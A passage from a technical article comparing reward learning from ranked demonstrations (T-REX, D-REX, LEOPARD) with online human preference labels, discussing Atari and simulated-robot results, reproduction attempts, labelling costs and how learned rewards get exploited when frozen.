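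The source of the demonstrations probably also made the task easier. They came from snapshots of one agent as it improved at the game, so they differed mainly in how well it played. Recordings by several people would also differ in style, and a reward network could learn to reward style instead of quality. PPO both produced the demonstrations and optimised the learned reward, so it could make the kind of improvements that distinguished the better recordings from the worse ones. Brown and colleagues also tested rankings with errors, including some by crowd workers, but all the scores in the table come from a perfect ranking.

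### Results on three simulated robots

In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot has to run forward as fast as possible without falling. HalfCheetah has two legs, Hopper has one and Ant has four. Brown and colleagues again trained PPO on the true reward, saved 100 checkpoints during training and recorded a run of 1,000 steps from each. They gave T-REX only the worst runs, grouped into overlapping stages, each including better runs than the last. The next table gives the distance travelled, with PPO trained on the true reward as an upper reference.

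| Robot and stage | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
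| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

These figures are averages over five PPO runs with five trials each, so they don't have the best-of-three problem. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings.

HalfCheetah shows most clearly how T-REX went beyond its demonstrations. In the first stage, the demonstrator crawled, and the T-REX policy also crawled but covered almost four times the distance. With the better demonstrations of the third stage, the policy learned an upright gait and covered 72% of the distance that PPO did with the true reward. T-REX seems to have learned that moving forward faster is better and to have improved the gait it was shown, but it didn't get from crawling to running when the demonstrations showed only crawling.

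The Hopper results are weaker evidence for the value of rankings. GAIL, which used no ranking, also beat the best demonstration in all three stages. It scored slightly higher than T-REX in the second, although the difference is well within the spread of the results. Some of the improvement on this robot evidently doesn't depend on knowing which demonstration was better.

Ant is the clearest failure among the robots. In the second stage, T-REX had 40 demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.64 units, but its policy covered only 7.34. Cloning covered 26.56, so imitating the demonstrations worked much better than learning a reward from their ranking. The first stage counts as a success, but its policy covered 4.93 units, under 3% of what PPO achieved with the true reward. The second-stage policy went only slightly farther, despite having more and much better demonstrations to learn from.

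### Checking whether the reward extrapolates

The learned reward limits how good the policy can be, so Brown and colleagues also examined the reward directly. Their *extrapolation plots* show each trajectory as a point, with its true return on the horizontal axis and the return predicted by the learned reward on the vertical axis. The plots include the demonstrations and trajectories the network never saw, some far better than any demonstration. If the points for unseen trajectories continue the upward trend of the demonstrations, the reward extrapolates well. If the points beyond the best demonstration are flat or scattered, the reward doesn't distinguish very good behaviour from mediocre behaviour.

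The plots for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders continued upward, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in all five. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a frame with no aliens left and the protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had destroyed all the aliens. This illustrates reward extrapolation, since the network had learned from partial successes that fewer aliens are better.

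However, the correlations in the plots do not always match how well the policies perform. Pong, Q\*bert and Hero all had weaker correlations, yet the Q\*bert policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. For the robots, Brown and colleagues attribute Ant's failure in the second stage to its weaker correlation, but their plot uses the first-stage demonstrations, so it is only indirect evidence about the second-stage result.

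The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* recommends such plots for checking whether extrapolation is feasible. This is sensible when developing a method, but the horizontal axis requires the true return, which isn't available in the situations T-REX is meant for. A plot also covers only the trajectories chosen for it. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that the learned reward scores highly, and may find some unlike any of those plotted.

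### Demonstrations by people

Brown and colleagues repeated the Atari experiment with recordings of novice players from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human gameplay. For each of five games, they chose 12 recordings with different scores. They again ranked the recordings by true score, so the players provided only the demonstrations.

T-REX clearly beat the best human game in three of the five titles. It scored 6,869 against 875 in Q\*bert, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders, and 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. Because people played the recorded games, these results show that the method doesn't depend entirely on snapshots of a PPO agent in training, which are a convenient source of demonstrations. These scores are also from the best of three training runs, but the margins are large.

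In the other two games, T-REX scored below the players' average. In Ms Pacman it scored 551, while the players averaged 818 and the best scored 1,360. In Montezuma's Revenge, which involves exploring a network of rooms and collecting keys, it scored 0, while the players averaged 1,275 and the best scored 2,600.

T-REX also failed in Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues point out that Hero and the other two games all involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims. In Hero, the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. The Hero network had learned at least something relevant, because it gave its lowest reward to a frame in which the player's own bomb killed the character. But the policy trained on that reward still scored nothing, while cloning reached 2,167.

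A likely explanation is that these games require long sequences of steps that have little visible effect until the last one. A clip of 50 to 100 observations may show a player walking down a corridor, but not whether the corridor led anywhere useful. In Breakout and Space Invaders, by contrast, each broken brick or destroyed alien is visible progress. Brown and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they left maze games to future work.

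### Later attempts to reproduce the results

Two follow-up papers from the same laboratory reused the 12 Atari demonstrations for five of the games. Both sampled many rewards, which varied in how probable they were given the ranking, instead of learning a single one. They then trained policies on the average reward and on the most probable one. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) built on the original T-REX networks. Policies trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in every game but Beam Rider, and those trained on the most probable reward did so in every game but Seaquest. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), the network also learned from additional prediction tasks, and policies trained on either reward beat the best demonstration in all five games.

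These papers support the main claim, but their results depend heavily on the details of the method. Policies trained from the same demonstrations and the same ranking scored from 879 to 5,870 on Beam Rider, with T-REX at 3,336. The changes didn't help in every game, and the Enduro score for the most probable reward fell from 570 in the first paper to 135 in the second.

Attempts outside the laboratory have had mixed results. DI-engine's *TREX*, the documentation of an open-source version, reports that the trained agent scored 200 at landing a simulated spacecraft, while the best demonstration scored about −50. The demonstrations were again snapshots of a PPO agent. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) applied T-REX to five simulated manipulation tasks, ranking demonstrations by an automatic similarity score. The predicted returns correlated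 well with the true ones in four tasks, but the policies beat behavioural cloning in only two, which is further evidence that a good correlation doesn't guarantee a good policy.

In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) combined the T-REX reward with *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored data alone. They used 12 standard datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker, ranked trajectories by true return, and ran every experiment five times. The learned reward slightly outperforms the true one in their main table, but that table uses the best result for each dataset from four versions, which ranked 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the trajectories. When the same share is used for every dataset, the average score is between 80.0 and 82.3, compared with 82.7 for the true reward, 48.6 for behavioural cloning and 36.4 for a constant reward.

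A learned reward that nearly matches the true one is still a strong result, and ranking 5% of the trajectories worked about as well as ranking all of them. But this tests a different ability from the Atari experiments. The offline algorithm penalises actions that differ from those in the data, so the policy has fewer chances to reach states where the reward network is unreliable. Sestini and colleagues also don't report how the policies compare with the best trajectories in each dataset.

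The least successful attempt was *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, 2020), by a team at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers. The team tried T-REX on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates a new level for each playthrough, using from 9 to 1,000 demonstrations. The learned rewards were often higher for the better of two clips, but their correlation with the true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative, and policies trained on them did very poorly. The predicted reward mostly rose with time, as the timing rule would encourage.

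Results improved a lot when the team replaced the inherited labels with the clips' true scores, which suggests that mislabelled clips were a large part of the problem. Each demonstration also came from a different level, so a high rank could reflect an easy level rather than good play. The project is weak evidence against T-REX in general, because it was informal and unfinished and the team did not rule out errors in their code. They came to doubt that continuing would be productive, and considered returning to the online preference labels of Christiano and colleagues.

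## Ranked demonstrations against labels collected during training

Ranked demonstrations and online preference labels can train a reward network with the same loss, so the choice between them depends on how much work they require from people and which behaviour they cover. Online labelling takes more of people's time, but it lets them correct errors in the learned reward.

### How the online loop runs

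The method of Christiano and colleagues starts with an untrained policy that acts almost at random, and then repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and the system cuts clips from its behaviour. They last 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.
2. The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs. Three reward networks, each trained on a different sample of the answers so far, predict which clip the person will prefer, and the system keeps the pairs on which they disagree most.
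3. The person judges each pair, and the system discards any pair that the person can't compare.
4. The reward networks train on the stored answers.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the average of the three networks' outputs as the reward. The improved policy then supplies the next clips.

In practice these steps overlap. People answer most of the questions early in training. A quarter of the questions for the robots, and 500 of the 5,500 for Atari, are about the untrained policy. The system then asks less and less often. On Atari, the rate halves by the time the policy has trained on 5 million frames and falls to a tenth of its initial value by 45 million. This schedule provides a usable reward early and leaves some questions for situations that the policy only reaches later.

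People gave 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. On Atari, policies trained on simulated labels came close to those trained on the true reward in Beam Rider and Pong, but in Breakout and Space Invaders they improved and did not match them. Training behaviours that had no existing reward function took 900 labels for a backflip, 800 for HalfCheetah running on one leg, and about 1,300 for the car in Enduro staying level with other cars.

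### What the judging costs

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and labelling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. At the US minimum wage, five hours of labelling cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added expert demonstrations to this method and tested it on nine games. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours per game. The demonstrations took much less time. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, totalling 12 minutes of play in Breakout and 84 in Q\*bert.

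The nine hours are also spread over the whole of training. When real people provided the labels, they labelled new clips about every six hours, after every 12 of the 500 training rounds. At that pace a run lasts about 250 hours, so someone has to come back about 40 times over ten days. T-REX's strongest practical advantage is that it needs no human input once the ranking is finished. One person can rank the recordings in a single sitting, and can use ones made years ago for another purpose.

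Counting labels exaggerates how much time ranked demonstrations save, because the judge has to watch each demonstration in full. If each lasts three minutes, watching all 66 pairs of T-REX's twelve demonstrations side by side takes 3.3 hours, while 3,400 clip labels take 4.5 hours. A consistent judge could save time by inserting each new demonstration into an existing ranking, which needs at most 33 comparisons, or by watching each demonstration once and rating it, which takes 36 minutes. Real judges are less consistent, so when Brown and colleagues hired crowd workers to compare the T-REX demonstrations, they collected six answers for each pair and let the majority outvote mistakes, which required at least 396 answers per game.

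The order itself also contains little information. Twelve games can be arranged in about 479 million ways, so a complete ranking holds about as much information as 29 yes-or-no answers, which take a little over two minutes to collect online at 750 an hour. T-REX can work with so little ranking information because the recordings already show play of very different quality, and because it cuts them into thousands of clips. The labels these clips inherit from the ranking are often wrong, whereas an online labeller judges the clips themselves.

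### Sixty-six comparisons against thousands

In an appendix, Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with the results of Ibarz and colleagues. They say T-REX used 12 demonstrations and at most 66 comparisons, while the other method used four to seven demonstrations and 3,400 labels. But the scores they quote for that method come from runs that used three to nine demonstrations and the full 6,800 labels, plus another 1,000 pairs labelled automatically.

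The table gives scores for the seven games that both papers used. The last two columns show runs without demonstrations, using rounded figures listed by Ibarz and colleagues. One column is from their own runs with *deep Q-learning* (DQN), which estimates the return that each action will lead to. The other is from Christiano and colleagues, who used 5,500 labels and A2C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly.

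| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration, Ibarz | Demonstrations and labels | Labels only, DQN | Labels only, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 79 | 85 | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 99,320 | 35,000 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
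| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 101,120 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

T-REX scored higher than the combined method in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and lower in the other four games. It beat its best demonstration in six of the seven games, while the combined method beat its own in three. Brown and colleagues emphasise this second comparison, which mostly reflects how good the demonstrations were. They report that the demonstrations used by Ibarz and colleagues were 38 times better than their own on average. Excluding Pong, where a ratio makes no sense, the ratio of the best demonstration scores ranges from 2.5 in Breakout to 169 in Seaquest, with a median of about 12. In Q\*bert, for example, T-REX had to beat 800 points and the combined method 99,450.

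The learning algorithm also limits the combined method. Ibarz and colleagues used *deep Q-learning from demonstrations* (DQfD), which pulls the policy towards copying the demonstrator by adding a penalty whenever the network fails to value the demonstrator's action above the alternatives by a set margin. They also list scores for DQfD trained on the true reward, without preference labels, and these beat the best demonstration in only four of the nine games. DQfD did so in three games with a learned reward, so the combined method's low count is mainly evidence about DQfD.

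The experiments also differed in ways that favour one side or the other. Ibarz and colleagues trained for 200 million frames, and T-REX for 50 million. The T-REX scores are from the best of three runs, whereas those of Ibarz and colleagues are averages. Ibarz and colleagues also hid the ends of games from the agent, because an ending reveals something about the task, and replaced each one with a penalty that the reward network had to learn. In Seaquest this penalty was too small to teach the agent to surface for air, which limited the score in all versions of their method and probably explains why T-REX scored higher there.

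The two runs that used only labels are a somewhat fairer comparison, because they don't involve expert demonstrations or DQfD's extra penalty. T-REX beats each of them in three of six games and loses in the other three. But the two runs differ greatly. Their scores were 3,000 and 10,000 in Beam Rider, and 1,600 and 0 in Enduro. If changing the learning algorithm affects scores this much, we can't tell from these scores which kind of feedback is better.

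They do show that 66 error-free comparisons of varied recordings can produce results in the same range as thousands of error-free labels on clips. A program derived both T-REX's 66 comparisons and the labels in the combined runs from the game's true score, so the appendix doesn't test whether people would find one kind of judgement easier or make fewer mistakes with it.

### Correcting the reward as the learner changes

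Suppose the reward network for the mug-lifting robot gives high rewards whenever the mug is high up, because the mug ended on the shelf in every good recording. During practice, the policy learns to toss the mug in the air because this earns more reward than putting it down. No demonstration includes a toss, so the ranking doesn't train the network to score tosses low, and a policy trained on a fixed reward will keep tossing. With online labels, a person will eventually compare a clip of a toss with one of an ordinary lift. The person picks the lift, the reward for tossing falls, and the policy changes.

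Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training and none afterwards. The policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They conclude that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

This experiment tests ranked demonstrations only indirectly, because the early clips came from a policy that could barely play. T-REX's recordings include much better play, and with a fixed reward T-REX did well in most games. But its reward for Pong failed in a similar way. Brown and colleagues found that it favoured longer games without a clear win or loss.

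In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward network from their most successful run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than a policy trained alongside its reward, even though the frozen network had already learned from every label collected during a successful run. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The return predicted by the network kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the network wrongly scored as good. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen rewards. When labelling continued, the exploits appeared in the clips and the network stopped rewarding them.

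This is the best evidence for online labels, and it applies directly to T-REX, whose reward is always frozen. It also suggests that a learned reward is reliable mainly for behaviour like that in its training clips. A second policy that learns in a different order can reach states where the same reward network is wrong.

Correction is slower and less certain than the mug example suggests. On the full schedule, the number of labels per 100,000 steps falls from about 50 at the start to about 5 at the end. Five pairs of clips cover only 250 of those 100,000 steps, so an exploit has to be common before a person is likely to see it. The human labellers also worked in batches six hours apart, and the policy could repeat the exploit between batches. In a game, this only wastes computing time, but a real robot could break many mugs in that time.

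### States the learner never reaches

Online labels can only cover what the learner does, so they are of little use when it makes no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull before reaching the first key. A policy that acts at random almost never gets there, so both clips in nearly every pair show no progress, and the judge can only call a tie. Without demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues' policies made no progress in this game or in Private Eye, however many labels they received.

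Demonstrations solve this problem because they show states that the learner wouldn't find by itself. Ibarz and colleagues used them to train the policy before any labelling, so that the first clips showed reasonable play. In Q\*bert, the policy scored higher with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

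Training the reward network on the right states is not enough if the policy can't reach them. T-REX trains its policy from scratch, and it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge even with human demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues scored about 3,000 there by also training the policy on the demonstrator's actions. But their demonstrations were much better too, with a best score of 34,900 compared with 2,600 for T-REX's, so the difference in method explains only part of the gap.

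Demonstrations can also lower the final score, as they did in Enduro, where the policies easily beat the expert's average of 641 points. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out DQfD's copying penalty during training. This helped in Enduro but reduced scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the policy still depended on the expert.

### Mistakes that live judges introduce

A person who watches the learner can also mislead it. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the simulated labels with labels from contractors, scores improved only in Beam Rider, were similar in most games, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

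Some of this was due to slips, since the contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at that rate made little difference in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from the contractors trying to help. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. They also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless movement instead of exploring.

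Short clips make these mistakes more likely because they seldom show the outcome. In 1.7 seconds of Pong, a judge often sees a hit but not a point, so it is natural to reward hitting the ball. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore how the agent had got into a situation and judge only what happened in the clip. A person who ranks whole games sees who won, and is less likely to mistake a means for the end. T-REX loses part of this advantage when it cuts the recordings up for training.

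Human judgement of short clips can help as well. For the four-legged Ant robot, Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their labels worked significantly better than simulated ones. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. In both cases, people rewarded behaviour that leads to success. Someone labelling clips during training has to guess which intermediate steps matter, and usually finds out whether the guess was right only from the policy's later behaviour.

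### Methods that use both

The usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to learn from the demonstrations first and then use the comparisons to improve the result. Ibarz and colleagues train a policy this way, while DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward. DemPref uses demonstrations to form an initial estimate of how much each feature of the task matters and how uncertain that estimate is. It then selects trajectories for a person to compare that would reduce the uncertainty.

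Ibarz and colleagues also turned demonstrations into preference labels. In some runs, they paired each clip from the policy's initial behaviour with a random clip from the demonstrations, and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. With 500 questions put to humans, this gave 1,000 additional pairs without taking any more human time. The extra pairs improved the scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. They lowered the score in Breakout, where the best strategy is to break a hole in the wall and send the ball behind it, which the demonstrator never did.

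They also tried labelling pairs in which both clips came from demonstrations, which is close to what T-REX does, and it made no difference. This is weak evidence against ranking demonstrations, because their expert played consistently well in most games, so the clips differed little in quality. The result does suggest that a ranking adds little when the demonstrations are all good and the learner also receives online labels.

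*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (AILP), by Taranovic and colleagues, combines demonstrations and preference labels by adding a loss for the labels to adversarial training like GAIL's.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, go further and put every kind of feedback into a single loss. (Jason Brown, the first author, is not the Brown of T-REX.) Their method, LEOPARD, accepts preferences between clips, good demonstrations, failed demonstrations, and rankings within the good and failed groups. It turns all of these into statements that one trajectory is better than another:

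- A preference label ranks one clip above another.
- Every good demonstration ranks above everything the learner does.
- Every failed demonstration ranks below everything the learner does.
- Any ranking the person gives within the good or failed demonstrations is kept as it is.

For each trajectory $\tau_i$, LEOPARD then computes the probability that a judge would choose it from a set containing itself and every trajectory ranked below it:

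$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta \hat{R}(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta \hat{R}(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta \hat{R}(\tau_k)}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the predicted return and $\beta$ describes how reliable the feedback source is. When only one trajectory ranks below $\tau_i$ and $\beta$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, plus a term that penalises abrupt changes in reward along a trajectory. This penalty makes the reward easier for a policy to learn from.

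Suppose two demonstrations have predicted returns of 3 and 2 and are ranked in that order, and a run by the learner has a predicted return of 1. If $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing the better demonstration from all three is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1)$, or 0.67. The probability of then choosing the second demonstration over the learner's run is 0.73. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logs of these probabilities, 0.41 + 0.31, or 0.72.

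Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the total loss is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the reward puts every pair in the right order. Each probability is then above one half, so the exponential for the chosen trajectory is larger than the sum of the others in its set. The converse does not hold, since the example has a loss of 0.72 even though all its returns are in the right order.

LEOPARD differs from T-REX mainly in comparing demonstrations with the learner's own behaviour, and it repeats the comparison as the learner changes. If the robot starts tossing the mug, LEOPARD immediately ranks the tosses below every good demonstration. This provides some of the correction that online labels offer, without anyone having to watch the robot or label its behaviour.

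The same rule produces wrong rankings once the learner outperforms the demonstrator. Suppose the best recording takes 30 seconds and the robot learns to place the mug cleanly in 25. LEOPARD still ranks the recording above the robot's run, so the loss pushes the reward in the wrong direction, much as the automatic labels did in Breakout. Preference labels between the learner's own clips may counteract this, but they aren't guaranteed to. T-REX avoids the problem because it never compares a demonstration with the learner. Brown, Ek and Mullins made a related exception for failed demonstrations in one environment, Cliffwalking, where the learner can easily do just as badly.

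They compared LEOPARD with AILP and with a two-stage method that learns a reward from demonstrations using *DeepIRL*, a deep version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and then fine-tunes it on preferences. They did 16 training runs for each combination of environment, method and amount of feedback. They report that LEOPARD beat both other methods by a significant margin when it had a limited number of preferences and good demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, it generally beat them and at worst matched them. Mixing several kinds of feedback was often better than using one.

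The results are less likely to be due to chance with sixteen runs than with the three used in the Atari papers. But all the feedback was simulated. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and the errors in the preference labels exactly followed the Bradley-Terry model, which LEOPARD assumes. These conditions favor LEOPARD, and because the demonstrating agents were well trained, the experiments can show little about what happens when the learner outperforms them.

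### Making the judging easier

Recent studies with real robots have paid more attention to what people find easy to judge. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can't attend to everything while they demonstrate a task. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. Asking for another demonstration makes them repeat a task they have already struggled with. Comparing two movements takes less effort, provided the robot asks about the right thing.

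Methods like DemPref start from an estimate based on the demonstrations, including their mistakes. If the arm often passed close to the person, the initial estimate may be that closeness doesn't matter, or is even desirable, and the early questions go towards correcting this. Merker and colleagues first sort the features of the task into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant. The robot keeps its estimate for features that the person handled carefully, such as distance to the laptop. It discards the estimate for features that the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as distance to an apple on the table, have a weight near zero. It then asks the question that should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most, usually about two movements that differ in distance to the person. The question comes with an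 explanation that tells the person which feature to look at.

In simulation, the corrected starting estimate did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning, with the largest gains when there were few questions. In a user study by Merker and colleagues, the starting estimate and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The user study is better evidence about the explanations than the simulation is, because the simulated person ignored every feature the explanation didn't mention, and real people may not. The method needs a list of candidate features in advance, whereas T-REX and the Atari methods learn from raw images.

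*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied how people experience teaching a robot by ranking its behaviour. Participants ranked sets of movements by a robot arm that handed them objects, and sets of gestures by Blossom, a small social robot. The robot produced new movements after each answer, so these were online rankings, but the difficulties participants described affect rankings of any kind.

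One common method asks the questions that are most informative for the robot. Once the robot's estimate of the user's preferences is nearly right, these questions compare movements that the user is predicted to like equally, and the geometry of the problem means that all of them are mediocre. A user who wants fast handovers keeps seeing medium-speed ones that differ in other ways, and concludes that the robot isn't learning. Another method, CMA-ES, samples new movements around the best ones so far. The movements improve but soon look too similar for people to rank reliably. Dennler and colleagues combine the two methods by drawing many samples around the best movements, grouping them into clusters, and showing one from the centre of each cluster. The options then improve over time and remain easy to tell apart, and non-expert users preferred this method to the alternatives.

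A fixed set of demonstrations doesn't allow this kind of choice. If two recordings of the mug are nearly identical, the person ranking them has to guess or call a tie. The only remedy is for the person with the joystick to record more attempts.

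## Making the ranking automatically by adding noise

Recording more attempts takes the operator's time. D-REX avoids this by generating the extra attempts with a noisy clone of the demonstrator, so the original demonstrations can all be of the same quality.

### From unranked demonstrations to a ranking

The *noise level* $\eta$ is the probability that a random action replaces the clone's own choice at any given step. D-REX has six steps:

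1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose several noise levels between 0 and 1.
3. Run the clone several times at each level. At every step it takes a uniformly random action with probability $\eta$, and its own preferred action otherwise.
4. Rank every run above all the runs with a higher noise level. Runs at the same level count as equal.
5. Train a reward network on the ranked runs with the T-REX loss.
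6. Train a new policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.

Cloning needs recorded actions, so D-REX, unlike T-REX, can't learn from videos alone. Brown and colleagues suggest that inferring the missing actions could remove this limitation.

In the mug example, random actions make the arm jerk, hit the shelf more often and sometimes drop the mug. Contact with the shelf becomes more common as the noise increases, so the network learns to give it a low reward. A mug standing on the shelf becomes rarer, so it gets a high reward. Anything equally common at every noise level, such as the colour of the wall, probably has no effect on the true reward, and the network can ignore it.

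The operator's habit of climbing first and then sliding sideways also becomes rarer as the noise increases, because random actions break it up. The learned reward may therefore favour this detour as well as the finished job. Noise shows which parts of the behaviour were not accidental, but it can't separate the operator's aims from their habits. The new policy can still outperform the operator if the reward for placing the mug outweighs the reward for the detour.

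Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels for the simulated robots, evenly spaced from 0 up to but not including 1, and ran the clone five times at each. For Atari they used five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and 20 runs at each, which also gives 100 runs. The Atari runs form 4,000 pairs from different noise levels, compared with 66 pairs from T-REX's twelve demonstrations. As in T-REX, they trained the reward network on clips cut from the runs. They sampled 40,000 pairs of clips for each Atari game. For the robots, they averaged the rewards of three networks and sampled 5,000 pairs to train each one.

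For the robots, they discarded any pair of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which they say made reward learning more stable. With levels 0.05 apart, this removes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels.

Brown and colleagues made two other adjustments for Atari. They set the lowest noise level to 0.02 rather than 0 because a clone without any randomness often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and the clone sometimes never did. They also added four recordings of 500 steps in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies collected it by staying at the start screen.

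The "do nothing" recordings add human knowledge about the task, since someone had to decide that inaction is worse than a bad attempt. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and note that doing nothing might be the best choice in very risky situations. Their claim that D-REX needs no extra supervision is therefore slightly too strong for Atari, although making four recordings per game takes almost no work.

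### Why random actions should make a policy worse

Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability $b$, and that there are $n$ possible actions, of which one is best in each state. With probability $1-\eta$ the clone chooses for itself and is wrong with probability $1-b$. With probability $\eta$ the action is random and is wrong with probability $1-1/n$. The share of suboptimal actions is therefore

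$$p(\eta) = (1-\eta)(1-b) + \eta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

When there are many actions, $1/n$ is close to zero and the formula simplifies to $p(\eta) = 1 - b(1-\eta)$. A clone with $b = 0.6$ then makes 40% suboptimal choices without noise, 70% at $\eta = 0.5$, and 100% when every action is random. With only four actions, the shares are 40%, 57.5% and 75%. Noise adds mistakes only if $b > 1/n$, that is, if the clone chooses better than chance.

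The formula also shows why discarding pairs with similar noise levels helps. A 50-step clip from this clone contains 20 bad actions on average without noise, 21.5 at a noise level of 0.05 and 29 at 0.3. If mistakes are independent, the noisier clip has fewer bad actions in about a third of pairs when the levels are 0 and 0.05, but in only about 3% when they are 0 and 0.3.

However, more bad actions don't always mean a lower return. A random twitch can knock the mug over when the arm is beside the shelf, but does no harm while the arm waits above the table. A random action can also help, such as by releasing the ball when a cloned policy is stuck in Breakout. The formula doesn't account for these differences between states, or for how one mistake leads to others.

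Brown and colleagues write in their main text that they prove that returns fall with high probability as noise increases, but the appendix proves less than this. It shows that the number of bad actions rises, and then adapts an earlier result on cloning to give

$$J(\pi_\eta) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\,(1 - b(1-\eta))$$

where $\pi_\eta$ is the noisy clone, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $T$ is the number of steps. If $J$ is a return, as it is in the rest of the paper, the inequality is trivial because no policy has a higher return than the optimal one. In the earlier result $J$ is a cost, so the inequality limits how bad the noisy clone can be. The limit rises with the noise, but the actual cost could stay the same or fall.

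The better evidence comes from experiments in which Brown and colleagues ran clones at many noise levels in two robot tasks and seven Atari games, and plotted the average true return at each level. With little noise, the clones tended to match the demonstrator's average return. As the noise increased, their average fell almost steadily to that of a random policy. Because these are averages, individual runs can still be ranked in the wrong order.

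### Results on two robots and seven games

All the demonstrations came from partly trained PPO agents, as in the main T-REX experiments. This time Brown and colleagues took them from one stage of training for each task, when the agent was clearly better than random play and clearly worse than a fully trained agent. They used ten demonstrations for each Atari game and one for HalfCheetah. The scores below are averages over 20 trials, from the best of three training runs.

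| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 | −115.9 | 85.2 |
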